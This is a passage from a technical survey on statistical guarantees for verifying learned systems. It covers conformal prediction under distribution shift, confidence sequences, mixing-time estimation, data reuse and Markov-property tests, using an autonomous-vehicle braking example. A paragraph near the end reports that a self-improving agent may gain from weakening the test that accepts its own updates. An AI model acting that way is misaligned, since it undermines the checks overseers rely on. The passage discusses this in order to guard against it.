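*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the largest loss of coverage. Eniolade trained five classifiers on 279 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, and used another 60 for conformal calibration. The resulting sets of possible diagnoses should contain the right one for 90% of patients. Four of the five classifiers reached this target on 61 other patients from the same hospital, but all five were at 25% or below on 97 patients from a hospital in Boston.

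In the Indian data, 62.5% of patients had the disease, compared with 23.7% in Boston. The Boston records also lacked seven of the 24 features, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data. Coverage in Boston was close to the share of patients with the disease, as one would expect if the classifiers labelled nearly everyone as ill. Eniolade presents the comparison as a stress test, not a formal validation. Because more than one thing changed between the hospitals, the comparison cannot show how much the difference in prevalence alone would have reduced coverage.

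Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, changed much less. They calibrated four open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Then they added an invented conversation to the same kind of questions, in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%, with little variation between random seeds. When the other agents disagreed with each other or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%. The questions came from the same sets in every condition, so comparing only the questions would have shown no shift.

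*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) studies certificates that an updated model is no worse than the old one, within a tolerance. They rely on a confidence sequence for the difference between the two models' error rates, which is a series of intervals that should all contain the true difference at once with 95% probability. When the data didn't drift, the intervals missed the true difference in only one of 4,290 streams. When it did, Balachandran compared the intervals with a running average of the difference, and they missed it at some point in 6.4% of streams with smooth drift and 15.9% with sudden bursts. The theory still guarantees coverage of an average under drift, as Hoeffding's inequality does, but that average weights the observations differently from the running average.

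Balachandran then restarted the sequence every 2,000 observations and compared it with the average for each window. In a test with 429 streams for each type of drift, the sequence missed that average in 0.01% of windows under smooth drift and 6.5% under bursts, some of which were shorter than a window. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because each stream has 20 windows, so the share of streams with at least one miss under bursts could be well above 6.5%.

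### When the deployed system changes its environment

Cheung and colleagues assume that the environment changes independently of the policy, but a deployed system can also change its environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists the coupling between policy and environment among the things verification must account for.

A new policy usually visits some states more often than the old one did. The robust bound still holds in that case because it covers any policy, but it can fail if the transition probabilities themselves change with the policy.

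Suppose that in the records from human drivers, pedestrians step onto the crossing late on 5% of approaches. Vehicles brake hard either way, and they skid with probability 0.105 if someone steps out late and 0.005 otherwise, which gives 0.01 overall. After the automatic vehicles arrive, pedestrians notice that these vehicles always brake for them. Within a few months, someone steps out late on 30% of approaches, and the skid probability is

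0.7 · 0.005 + 0.3 · 0.105 = 0.035.

Although the vehicle, controller and road have not changed since certification, the vehicle exceeds the 0.02 limit once late steps occur on more than 15% of approaches.

More records from human drivers would not have revealed this, because the pedestrians had not yet changed their habits. A long enough trial with automatic vehicles could reveal it. Suppose the engineers run such a trial, redesign the controller to approach more slowly, and certify the new controller from the trial data. Pedestrians may change their habits again in response to the slower approach, and the new certificate would then be based on habits they formed around the old controller. The engineers need a controller that is safe in the environment its deployment creates, but before deployment they only have data from environments shaped by other controllers and drivers.

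Robust verification can allow for the pedestrians' response if the interval is wide enough, because the computation is the same whatever causes the change. To cover late steps on up to 30% of approaches, the upper end of the interval has to be at least 0.035. The engineers have to use their judgement about pedestrians to choose the 30%, because the braking records contain no information about it. The vehicle fails the requirement with that interval, so the site would have to lower the approach speed or put a barrier at the crossing before certifying the vehicle.

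## Independent samples and mixing

Even if the skid probability never changes, the vehicle's interval can be too narrow. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent observations, so the half-width of 0.0051 is valid only if a skid in one recorded braking does not change the probability of a skid in another.

### Cutting a trajectory into independent draws

Engineers usually record long trajectories, in which neighbouring states are not independent. For example, a vehicle near the crossing now was near it a second ago. But under the Markov property, each time the system takes the same action in the same state, the next state is an independent draw from the same distribution. Kueffner and colleagues can therefore sample whole paths through an MDP and still analyse each state-action pair separately, treating the next states that follow it as independent draws.

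Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the draws may still depend on each other subtly. For example, if the site withdraws a vehicle after its first skid, a vehicle with 50 recorded brakings must have stopped safely in the first 49, so the number of records reveals most of the outcomes.

We can picture the data as a long list of independent outcomes, drawn in advance for each state and action, from which the system takes the next entry whenever it performs that action in that state. How many entries the system uses can depend on their values, but an interval computed from the first m entries is still valid if the analyst fixed m beforehand. Strehl and Littman's learning algorithm uses only the first m experiences of each state and action, and they show that bounds like Hoeffding's still hold for it.

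The entries stop being independent when the state omits a lasting condition, such as the weather, because one skid is then evidence of a wet road, which makes other skids more likely.

### A thousand days of weather

Suppose the 100,000 brakings come from 1,000 days with 100 brakings each. All brakings on one day share the weather, and the weather on different days is independent. It makes no difference whether one vehicle braked 100 times that day or 100 vehicles braked once each, because the road conditions were the same.

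The engineers can still compute a valid interval by treating the day as the unit. For each day, they calculate the share of brakings that ended in a skid. These shares are 1,000 independent numbers between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to them however strongly the brakings within a day depend on each other. The half-width is

√( ln 200 / 2,000 ) ≈ 0.051,

which puts the upper end of the interval at about 0.061. The requirement of 0.02 is no longer verified, although the records are the same as before.

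More brakings per day would not narrow this interval. With an observed skid rate of 0.01, bringing the upper end down to 0.02 would take the engineers about 26,500 days, or 73 years, at one site. They could collect the data sooner by using several sites with independent weather.

### The design effect

The interval is this wide partly because it allows for the case in which all brakings on a day have the same outcome. Weather rarely has such a strong effect. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two brakings on the same day. ρ is 0 if the brakings are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

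The variance of a sum of m outcomes consists of m individual variances and m(m−1) covariances, each equal to ρ times a variance. The variance of the average is therefore larger than for independent outcomes by the factor

1 + (m−1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 100,000 brakings are worth about 16,800 independent ones. A correlation of this size would arise if one day in six were wet and vehicles skidded with probability 0.06 on wet days and never on dry ones.

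| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Half-width | Upper end | Below 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0151 | yes |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 50,300 | 0.0073 | 0.0173 | yes |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 16,800 | 0.0126 | 0.0226 | no |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.061 | no |

The data fall short of the requirement once ρ exceeds about 0.028. A larger fleet helps only up to a point, because each day's brakings count as at most 1/ρ independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, that is 20 per day, or 20,000 over the 1,000 days, which is still too few.

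The two middle rows are approximations. The design effect corrects the variance, but Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent observations, so putting an effective sample size into its formula gives no proven coverage. The engineers also have to estimate ρ from the same 1,000 days.

Dependence reduces the coverage of narrow intervals more than that of wide ones. Suppose the true skid probability is 0.01, ρ is 0.05, and the engineers wrongly treat all 100,000 brakings as independent. Hoeffding's interval still almost always contains the true value, because its half-width is nearly seven times the actual standard deviation of the estimate. The Clopper-Pearson interval is about six times narrower, and its coverage drops from 99% to about 70%. If the engineers know ρ, they can use the Clopper-Pearson method with the effective sample size. The upper end is then about 0.012, so the vehicle passes,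 though this interval is only approximate.

Video data raise the same problem. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) studies an aircraft braking system in which a neural network detects no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, and the probability of missing a sign must stay below 0.0002 per taxi operation. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images, independently each time, the probability of seven or more misses is about 0.00005. If it still misses the sign in 10% of images overall, but either in all 12 images or in none, the probability is 0.1, which is 500 times the limit.

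Pai assumes independence when deriving requirements for the network but rules out that assumption when verifying them, because successive video images are correlated. The derivation calls for at least 26,393 independent samples to measure the network's error rate. At 12 images per sign, that many images could come from only about 2,200 encounters with a sign, so counting each image as an independent sample would overstate the evidence.

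### Mixing in place of independence

Treating the day as the unit assumes that days are independent, but wet weather tends to last. Suppose a dry day is followed by a wet one with probability 0.02, and a wet day by a dry one with probability 0.1. One day in six is still wet in the long run, but a wet spell now lasts ten days on average.

A mixing condition limits how long such dependence can last. For a Markov chain with finitely many states, the usual measure is the mixing time, the smallest number of steps after which the probability of being in any given group of states is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. For this weather, it is 10 days. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, explain that one has to wait roughly this long for a draw that behaves as if it were independent. The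 1,000 days are therefore worth roughly 100 independent ones.

To get a bound from dependent data, an analyst can cut the record into blocks and use only blocks separated by gaps much longer than the mixing time. These blocks are almost independent, and a small addition to the failure probability δ covers the remaining dependence. But the analyst has to know how long the gaps must be.

Other bounds contain the rate of mixing explicitly. An extended version of the paper by Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) uses an inequality of this kind for the share of time π that a chain spends in a given state. If the chain is reversible and starts from its long-run distribution, the observed share over n steps misses π by more than ε with probability at most

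2 · exp( −nγε² / (4π(1−π) + 10ε) ).

Here γ is the spectral gap, a number between 0 and 1 that is small when the chain mixes slowly. It is 1 if every step is independent of the previous one, and 0.12 for the weather in the example. With n = 1,000, π = 1/6 and δ = 0.01, the bound puts the observed share of wet days within 0.087 of the true share if γ is 1, but only within 0.49 if γ is 0.12.

The engineers therefore need γ to know how far to trust their data, but γ depends on the transition probabilities 0.02 and 0.1, which they do not know. Estimating γ directly from the path is also circular, because the error bound that Hsu and colleagues prove for such an estimate has γ in the denominator. The bound therefore cannot rule out that γ is close to 0.

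Kueffner and colleagues describe a verification method for MDPs with unknown support that requires the mixing time as an input. Using a worst-case bound on the mixing time does not help much, because the available bound grows exponentially with the size of the MDP and the method would need an enormous number of samples.

### Confidence intervals for the mixing time

Hsu and colleagues avoided the circularity for finite chains by using the Markov property. The accuracy of an estimated transition probability depends on how often the path has visited the state, not on the mixing time. Their procedure counts the observed transitions, computes an interval for each transition probability, and calculates the long-run distribution and spectral gap of the estimated chain. It then bounds how far errors in the transition probabilities could have shifted these two results. This gives confidence intervals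 for the spectral gap γ and for π_min, the long-run share of the rarest state, using only a single observed path.

Known inequalities then bound the mixing time:

(1/γ − 1) · ln 2 ≤ mixing time ≤ (1/γ) · ln(4/π_min).

In the weather example, the exact values γ = 0.12 and π_min = 1/6 give limits of about 5 and 26 days, and the actual mixing time is 10 days. With real data, uncertainty about γ and π_min widens this range, but their intervals shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the path gets longer.

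The procedure requires a finite chain with constant transition probabilities and recorded states. The chain must also be ergodic, meaning that after some fixed number of steps it can be in any state, whatever the starting state. It must be reversible too, meaning that in the long run it moves from any state i to any state j as often as from j to i. Every ergodic chain with two states is reversible, but a chain that describes a vehicle driving around a one-way loop is not.

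Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains*, removed the requirement of reversibility and kept the others. They replace γ with a related quantity, the pseudo-spectral gap, which they compute by comparing the chain over several steps with the same chain run backwards. Their method may need a much longer path. If the rarest state has a long-run share of 0.001 and the gap is 0.1, then up to constants and logarithmic factors, their bound requires about 4 million steps to estimate the gap to within 50%, while the 2017 bound for reversible chains requires about 40,000.

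Both methods work without a known mixing time, but they assume that the recorded state is complete. If the engineers record only whether each braking ended in a skid, the weather is a hidden state and the sequence of outcomes is generally not a Markov chain, so neither interval is valid. The methods are also impractical for very large models. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for some chains, no procedure can estimate γ well until the chain has visited each state many times on average. They conclude that the problem is intractable for large state spaces unless the chain has some known structure.

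### Paths that have not left one region

A slowly mixing chain can appear to mix quickly. Hsu and colleagues prove one of their lower bounds with two chains on the same two states. Both chains move from state 1 to state 2 with probability π̄ and otherwise stay in state 1. From state 2, one chain returns to state 1 with probability 1−π̄ and the other with probability 1/2. If π̄ is 0.001, their spectral gaps are 1 and 0.501. But a 250-step path from state 1 has about a 78% chance of never reaching state 2, and no procedure can then tell the chains apart.

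The error can be far larger when the path seldom leaves a group of states. Suppose a drain at the crossing blocks with probability 0.0002 per day, and a blocked drain clears with probability 0.0008 per day. In the long run the drain is blocked for a fifth of the time, and the crossing is often flooded during a blockage. If the drain is clear at the start, there is an 82% chance that the 1,000 days of records contain no blockage. Those records would still include many changes between wet and dry weather, and the skid rate might be about the same in the first 500 days as in the last 500. The engineers would estimate a mixing time of about 10 days, but the true figure is about 1,160 days.

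In this case, a valid confidence interval for the mixing time will be wide enough to warn the engineers if they have included the blocked drain in their list of states. *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory* (Wolfer, 2019) derives an interval whose width depends on the number of visits to the least-visited state. If the data contain no visits to the blocked state, they put no upper limit on the mixing time. If the engineers have not thought of the blocked drain, they will apply the same method to a chain of only wet and dry days, and it can give a narrow interval around the wrong value.

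The problem becomes much easier if one can restart the chain from any chosen state, as Hsu et al. and Wolfer and Kontorovich both note. Developers can do this in a simulator, and the engineers on the site could block the drain on purpose and record some brakings. But they can only do this for conditions they already know about.

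## Using the same data more than once

The vehicle's 99% interval is valid if the engineers decided in advance to record 100,000 brakings and then compute one interval. Many verification programs instead repeat sampling, inference and solving until the result is precise enough, as Meggendorfer and colleagues describe. Engineers may also look at their records before choosing the model's states or the exact requirement. In both cases, the data influence which interval ends up in the certificate, so the 99% confidence level is no longer guaranteed.

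### Checking until the result looks good

Suppose the vehicle's true skid probability is exactly 0.02, so it narrowly fails the requirement. The engineers compute a 95% interval after every 10,000 brakings and stop as soon as its upper end is below 0.02. At any one check, there is a 2.5% chance that this happens, but it only has to happen once for the vehicle to be certified. The probability of wrongly certifying the vehicle is therefore about 10% with ten checks and just under 20% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of checks grows.

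The last figure follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a 1924 theorem about how far the average of n independent observations strays from its expected value. At a sample size chosen in advance, the distance is usually no more than one or two standard deviations. But over an endless series of observations, it repeatedly reaches about √(2 ln ln n) standard deviations. This bound grows very slowly, from 2.3 at a million observations to 2.6 at a trillion, but it has no upper limit. An ordinary confidence interval extends a roughly fixed number of standard deviations on either side of the average, so it eventually misses the true value.

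Kueffner and colleagues prove that all the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper-Pearson, have this problem. If δ is small enough, there is at least one value of the transition probability for which the interval is certain to exclude that value at some sample size.

They illustrate the consequence with a four-state MDP. From the first state, the only action leads to a second state with probability p and to a dead end otherwise. The second state always leads to the target, so the probability of reaching the target from the first state is p. The learning procedure does not know that the second step is certain. Suppose it has sampled the first step many times but the second hardly at all, so the interval for the second step still runs from 0 to 1. Multiplying the two intervals then gives an interval from 0 to U, where U is the upper end of the interval for p.

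The procedure stops when this result is narrower than a chosen precision ε. If ε equals p, it stops exactly when U falls below p, which is when the result no longer contains the true value. By the law of the iterated logarithm, U always falls below p eventually, so the procedure always ends with a wrong answer, even though each interval was valid at its own sample size. The example is contrived, since ε has to equal p and anyone who knows the support can see that the second step is certain. But it shows that intervals valid at each fixed sample size may not be valid at a sample size that depends on the data.

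### The gap in six proofs

According to Kueffner and colleagues, six works on learned MDPs from 2021 to 2024, including Suilen and colleagues' work on anytime learning, use the full error probability δ in every round. The proofs treat the risk of error in the final round as if that round had been chosen in advance. But it is chosen because its interval looks precise, and an interval's precision can be related to whether it is wrong.

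In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) explain how this happens with the Clopper-Pearson interval. The interval is narrower when the observed share is close to 0 or 1, so a procedure that stops at a preset width is more likely to stop when the sample happens to be lopsided. With a 90% confidence level and a half-width of 0.05, they found that coverage fell below 90% for some true probabilities. Kueffner and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same procedure and conclude that the reasoning in the six proofs is wrong, because it relies only on the interval being valid at a fixed sample size.

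Results can still be correct when the proof behind them is wrong. Kueffner and colleagues looked for a case where the existing implementations with Hoeffding's interval fail reliably, but found none, which they attribute to the interval being conservative. For a skid probability of 0.01, the half-width is about sixteen standard deviations. By the law of the iterated logarithm, deviations reach that size only when ln ln n is about 130, which requires a sample size n larger than any data set will ever have.

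Budde and colleagues give another reason, which applies when there is only one probability to estimate. The width of Hoeffding's interval depends on the number of observations, not on their values. Someone who wants a half-width of 0.0051 can calculate beforehand that it takes 100,000 brakings, so stopping at that width is the same as fixing the sample size. In a larger MDP, the precision of the computed failure probability also depends on the estimates, so nobody can calculate the stopping point in advance.

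Hoeffding's interval thus protects against a mistake it was not designed for. A developer who replaces it with the narrower Clopper-Pearson interval, which is better for a fixed data set, loses most of this protection. Budde and colleagues also surveyed tools that estimate probabilities by simulating a known model. Ten let the user set a precision and then sample until they reach it. Only two of these ten used a sound method by default, and both used Hoeffding's.

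### Dividing δ over the rounds

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) had already avoided the problem with an algorithm that gives round i only the share δ/2ⁱ. These shares never add up to more than δ, so the chance that any round is wrong is at most δ, and the user can stop at any time. Kueffner and colleagues report that a bug in the original program kept it from dividing δ properly, but the theorem is correct.

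The cost depends on how δ is divided. In round i, that round's share δᵢ takes the place of δ in Hoeffding's formula. Halving the share every time makes δᵢ tiny after many rounds. Another choice is δᵢ = 6δ/(π²i²), which also adds up to δ but shrinks far more slowly. The following figures are for 100,000 brakings, an observed skid rate of 0.01 and a total δ of 0.01:

| Rounds so far | Brakings per round | Upper end, share halved each round | Upper end, share shrinking with i² |
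|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planned in advance | 100,000 | 0.0151 | 0.0151 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.0178 | 0.0172 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0293 | 0.0187 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.0691 | 0.0199 |

With the slower division, the engineers can check a thousand times and still verify the limit of 0.02, but with halving they can no longer verify it after a hundred checks. Collecting more data does not always fix this. If they check after every 100 brakings, the half-width never falls below about 0.059, because the shrinking share of δ eventually offsets the benefit of the new data. Kueffner and colleagues prove in general that halving does not work with rounds of equal length. It does work if each round is, say, twice as long as the last.

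### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval at every sample size, and with probability at least 1−δ all of these intervals are correct. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the interval at the stopping point being correct with at least that probability, for any stopping rule that uses only the data so far. The engineers can therefore check the interval after every braking and decide whether to stop collecting data, without weakening the guarantee.

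One way to construct such a sequence is through an imaginary bet. To decide whether a value q belongs in the interval for the skid probability, picture a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets on every braking, at odds that would be fair if q were the true value. Before each braking, the gambler predicts the probability of a skid from the earlier ones. After k skids in m brakings, the prediction is u = (k+1)/(m+2). If the vehicle skids, the gambler's capital changes by the factor u/q, and otherwise by (1−u)/(1−q). If q is the true value, the expected factor is

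q · u/q + (1−q) · (1−u)/(1−q) = 1,

so the gambler gains nothing on average, however good the predictions are. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the capital has at most a probability of δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The engineers remove q from the interval as soon as the capital exceeds 1/δ, which is 100 euros for δ = 0.01. They will remove the true value, at any time in an endless series of brakings, with a probability of at most 1%.

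For 1,000 skids in 100,000 brakings, this method gives an interval from about 0.0086 to 0.0116. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same records is 0.0092 to 0.0108, but it is valid only if the engineers planned to stop after 100,000 brakings. Letting them stop at any time makes the interval a little less than twice as wide. It is still much narrower than Hoeffding's interval for a single planned analysis.

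For an MDP, Kueffner and colleagues divide δ among all state-action pairs and run a separate confidence sequence for each pair. The program can update its bounds after every sample and use them to decide which actions to try next. Kueffner and colleagues also propose a test that directly bounds the average value of the next state. This test does not need an interval for each transition probability, so it does not have to divide δ among the possible next states.

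### Where the factor of 50 comes from

Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmark models with between 62 and 345,120 states, including wireless network protocols and a version of Pac-Man. Every method sampled until it knew the best achievable probability of reaching a goal to a preset precision. They ran each combination ten times, with a limit of two minutes per run, and compared the number of samples with that of the best method for the same model. These are the averages for six of the methods:

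| Method | Samples relative to the best method |
|---|---|
| Ashok and colleagues' method, reimplemented | 50 |
| Share of δ halved each round, Clopper-Pearson | 19 |
| Share of δ shrinking with i², Clopper-Pearson | 5.9 |
| Share of δ halved separately for each state and action, Clopper-Pearson | 1.6 |
| Confidence sequence from the bet described above | 1.5 |
| New test that bounds the value directly | 1.3 |

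The paper's headline figure, an average 50-fold saving in samples, is relative to the first row. Only a small part of that saving comes from confidence sequences in the narrow sense. The methods with scores of 19 and 1.6 both halve the share of δ and use Clopper-Pearson intervals, but the second counts rounds separately for each state and action and updates its bounds while it samples. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that the constant updates help the program sample where it matters most. Replacing the divided intervals with a confidence sequence lowers the score only from 1.6 to 1.5 or 1.3.

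The comparison covers the efficiency of 20 methods, all of them sound. It shows that a developer has little reason to keep an unsound method just to save samples, but it does not measure how often the unsound methods give wrong answers.

### Choosing the model on the data that certify it

A confidence sequence covers one fixed quantity at all sample sizes. That guarantee no longer applies if the engineers use the records to choose which quantity to estimate, for example by picking one because its interval looked good.

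Suppose the vehicle skids with probability 0.02 under all conditions, so it should never pass. The engineers sort the 100,000 brakings into 20 conditions, such as light loads in the morning, with 5,000 brakings each. They then ask under which conditions the vehicle is verifiably below the limit. If each test wrongly passes with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one condition passes is

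1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The lowest of the 20 observed skid rates will typically be about 0.016. If the engineers restrict the vehicle to the condition with that rate and report only its interval, the certificate looks like any other 95% result. By contrast, when engineers test many controllers on fresh data, a regulator can see and count every test.

The 64% is the chance that at least one of the 20 intervals is wrong. If the engineers had chosen the condition before seeing the data, the risk would have been 5%. It approaches 64% when they choose by a feature that wrong intervals tend to have, such as a low upper end. If the candidates share records, their errors are not independent. Twenty state abstractions built from the same brakings will often be wrong together, which makes the chance of at least one error smaller than 64%. In the worst case, though, the separate risks add up to 20 times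 5%, or 100%, so there is no guarantee.

Building a state abstraction involves many choices that can depend on the data. An analyst may merge two states because their observed skid rates are similar, or split the range of speeds at the value where the result looks best. In the second case, every speed at which the analyst could have split the range counts as a candidate, even if the analyst tried only two or three.

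The most robust remedy is to hold out half of the records. The engineers explore the other half as freely as they like, fix the model and the requirement, and then compute the interval from the held-out half. This works however they make their choices, even if they use judgement that nobody could write down as a list. The interval is wider by a factor of √2 than one computed from all the records, and the engineers can use the held-out half only once. If the vehicle fails and they revise the model in response, they need new records.

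They can instead keep all the records and correct for every candidate, by dividing δ equally among the candidates as they would among the transitions of a large model. The errors may then depend on each other in any way. Suppose the engineers are comparing alternative definitions of a skid, each of which uses all 100,000 records and happens to give an observed rate of 0.01. With δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's formula gives:

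| Approach | Records behind the interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| One definition, fixed in advance | 100,000 | 0.0151 |
| Correction for 20 definitions | 100,000 | 0.0164 |
| Half the records held back | 50,000 | 0.0173 |
| Correction for 1,000,000 definitions | 100,000 | 0.0198 |

For δ = 0.01, the correction gives a narrower interval than splitting the data evenly when there are fewer than 200 candidates. But the engineers have to list the candidates before they see the data, including any they would have tried if the data had come out differently.

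The reusable holdout, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a compromise between the two. A program keeps the certification data, and the engineers see only a separate set for exploration. When they ask for a quantity such as a skid rate, the program computes it on both sets. If the two values are close, it returns the one from the exploration set, which reveals almost nothing about the certification data. If they differ, it returns the value from the certification data with random noise added. The engineers can ask many questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, but the program returns only a limited number of these noisy values.

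Adding noise makes each answer less precise, so the final interval has to include a tolerance large enough to cover the noise. With an observed skid rate of 0.01 and a limit of 0.02, that tolerance must stay below 0.01, which requires a large set of certification data. The engineers must also never look at the certification records directly, which may be difficult when they need to investigate an accident.

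### A system that retrains and verifies itself

A vehicle might retrain its controller every night, add the day's records to its world model and verify itself again before morning. Whether this uses up δ depends on what has changed since the last verification.

Changing only the controller leaves the confidence level at 1−δ, because the worst-case bounds from the learned set cover every policy. The vehicle can therefore compare a million controllers against the same set and keep the best. This advantage disappears if it tests each controller directly on recorded runs, because each controller then has its own chance of performing better on those runs than it would in general.

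If new records are added every night, the certificates require either a confidence sequence or a δ divided over the nights. If every nightly certificate used the full δ of 0.01, the theory would only limit the expected number of wrong certificates to 3.65 a year. With a confidence sequence, all of them are right with probability at least 99%, provided that the list of states stays the same and the other premises hold.

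Revising the states after a failed verification is the difficult case. A program that splits and merges states until the vehicle passes uses the certification data to choose its model, as the engineers did with the 20 conditions. For the guarantee to hold, the program needs either a list of permitted models fixed in advance or fresh records for every attempt. Even with fresh records, it has to divide δ among the attempts, since an unsafe vehicle may eventually pass if it gets unlimited attempts at a fixed δ.

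Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this problem for systems that learn to predict labels from examples. One of their illustrations is a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. They propose accepting a change only if the new predictor belongs to a family fixed before the validation data were seen, and its error on those data is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old one's. With probability at least 1−δ, ε bounds the difference between measured and true error for every member of the family at once, and τ is the improvement the developer wants to be sure of. The margin contains ε twice because the measured error may be up to ε too high for the old predictor and up to ε too low for the new one.

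Under this rule, the system can use the same validation data for any number of changes, even if each depends on earlier results. With probability at least 1−δ, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. The rule again corrects for all candidates, but here the family can be infinite if its VC dimension is limited. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the family's members can label in every possible way.

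The margin can limit how many updates a system accepts. Suppose the vehicle has an ice detector that is wrong on 5% of 100,000 independent validation images, and the family contains a million possible detectors. For δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε = 0.0098, so a new detector must have a measured error of about 3% or less to replace the old one. The next would have to reach about 1.1%, and after that no improvement could be large enough, so the system could accept at most two updates before it needed new validation data.

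Wang and colleagues require a fresh validation set or a reusable holdout if the developer uses the validation data to adjust the family or the thresholds. They prove that if the system can extend the family without limit, no number of examples can guarantee learning for every distribution. Their theorems also assume independent examples from one fixed distribution, which a vehicle that drives differently after each update does not supply.

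The rule works only if the system cannot change it. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that gains from accepting changes may also gain from weakening the test for accepting them. Someone has to make the test unalterable, enforce it from outside the system, or require changes to it to pass a second test, which then needs the same protection. They do not claim to solve this regress. The vehicle's nightly retraining must not be able to alter the list of permitted models, the value of δ, or the record of how much of δ it has already used.

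## Whether the premises can be tested before deployment

Before the vehicle goes into service, the engineers can use statistical tests to check some of the premises against their records. A test computes a number from the data, such as the difference between two skid rates, and rejects the premise when a number that extreme would be unlikely if the premise were true. A rejection is good evidence that something is wrong. If the test does not reject the premise, the premise may still be false in a way that the test cannot detect.

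### Level, power and consistency

The level α of a test is the highest probability with which it rejects a true premise. Its power against a particular violation is the probability that it rejects when that violation is present. A test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has level 5% and power 5% against every violation, so power is useful only where it exceeds the level. A test is consistent if it converges to the right answer as the data grow without limit, whether or not the premise holds.

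Suppose the engineers want to know whether the skid probability changed while they recorded the 100,000 brakings. They compare the first 50,000 with the last 50,000 and reject a constant probability if the two skid rates differ by more than about 0.0012. For independent brakings and a skid probability of 0.01, this test has a level of 5%. Its chance of rejecting depends on what happened:

| Skid probability during recording | Chance of rejection |
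|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 5% |
| 0.00975 in the first half, 0.01025 in the second | 12% |
| 0.009 in the first half, 0.011 in the second | 89% |
| 0.004, then 0.034 after 80,000 brakings | almost 100% |
| 0.004 in summer, 0.034 in winter, over two full years | 5% |
| 0.01 on average throughout, but brakings on the same day share the weather | 42% |

The seasons change the skid probability by 0.03, but the test has no useful power to detect this change because each half of the records contains one summer and one winter. An engineer who thought to compare winter with summer would find the difference at once.

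In the last row, there are 100 brakings a day, and the correlation between two brakings on the same day is 0.05. The long-run skid probability stays the same, but the test rejects far more than 5% of the time, because its 5% level assumes independent brakings. After a rejection, the engineers cannot tell whether the skid probability changed or the brakings were dependent.

When a test does not reject, its power determines what one can conclude. Mayo (2019) explains that the reasoning requires a specific alternative that the test would very probably have detected. Here, a failure to reject is good evidence against a rise from 0.009 to 0.011 but almost no evidence against a rise a quarter that size. Mayo also warns against calculating power for the difference observed in the data. If the test did not reject, that figure can never exceed 50%, so it does not measure how sensitive the test was.

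Testing a premise requires naming a specific alternative, because "anything else" is too broad to test against. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, writes that testing a model "only pushes back the problem", since the alternative is another set of assumptions. Whatever the record, "anything else" includes an environment that was certain to produce exactly that sequence of stops and skids, so no record could count against it.

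### Testing the Markov property

Under the Markov property, the next state is independent of earlier states, given the current state and action. If there are only a few states, the engineers can test this by grouping their records by current state and action and checking within each group whether the next state is related to earlier ones.

Comparing repeated hard brakings of the same vehicle can expose the hidden brake fault that makes a tenth of the vehicles skid with probability 0.1 while the others never skid. If the engineers record two hard brakings from each of 50,000 vehicles, about 500 vehicles skid the first time. Under the Markov property, about five of these would skid again, but because of the fault about 50 do, so the test is almost certain to reject the property. With only 500 vehicles, there is a 61% chance that none skids twice and the fault goes unnoticed.

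The same test cannot detect the unrecorded ice that the drivers could see. If the presence of ice is independent from one approach to the next, the recorded sequence has the Markov property, even though the drivers' choice of when to brake hard makes the model wrong for the automatic controller.

When states are numerous or continuous, most groups contain too few records to compare. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, instead train two predictors. One forecasts the next state from the current state and action, and the other infers the previous state and action from the current ones. Under the Markov property, the errors of the two predictors are unrelated, because the present accounts for everything the past and future have in common. The test multiplies forward errors by backward errors and averages the products over the data. It repeats this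 for 100 randomly chosen pairs of functions of the states and for several time gaps, and rejects the Markov property if the largest average is too far from zero. The expected average is zero if either predictor is exactly right, which makes the test less sensitive to errors in each.

The test has premises of its own. The trajectories have to be independent of each other, and whoever chose the actions must have followed a fixed policy that uses only the current state. The predictors have to improve quickly enough as the data grow, and if the trajectories are long, the influence of past states has to fade quickly enough. Even then, the test's significance level is correct only in the limit of infinite data.

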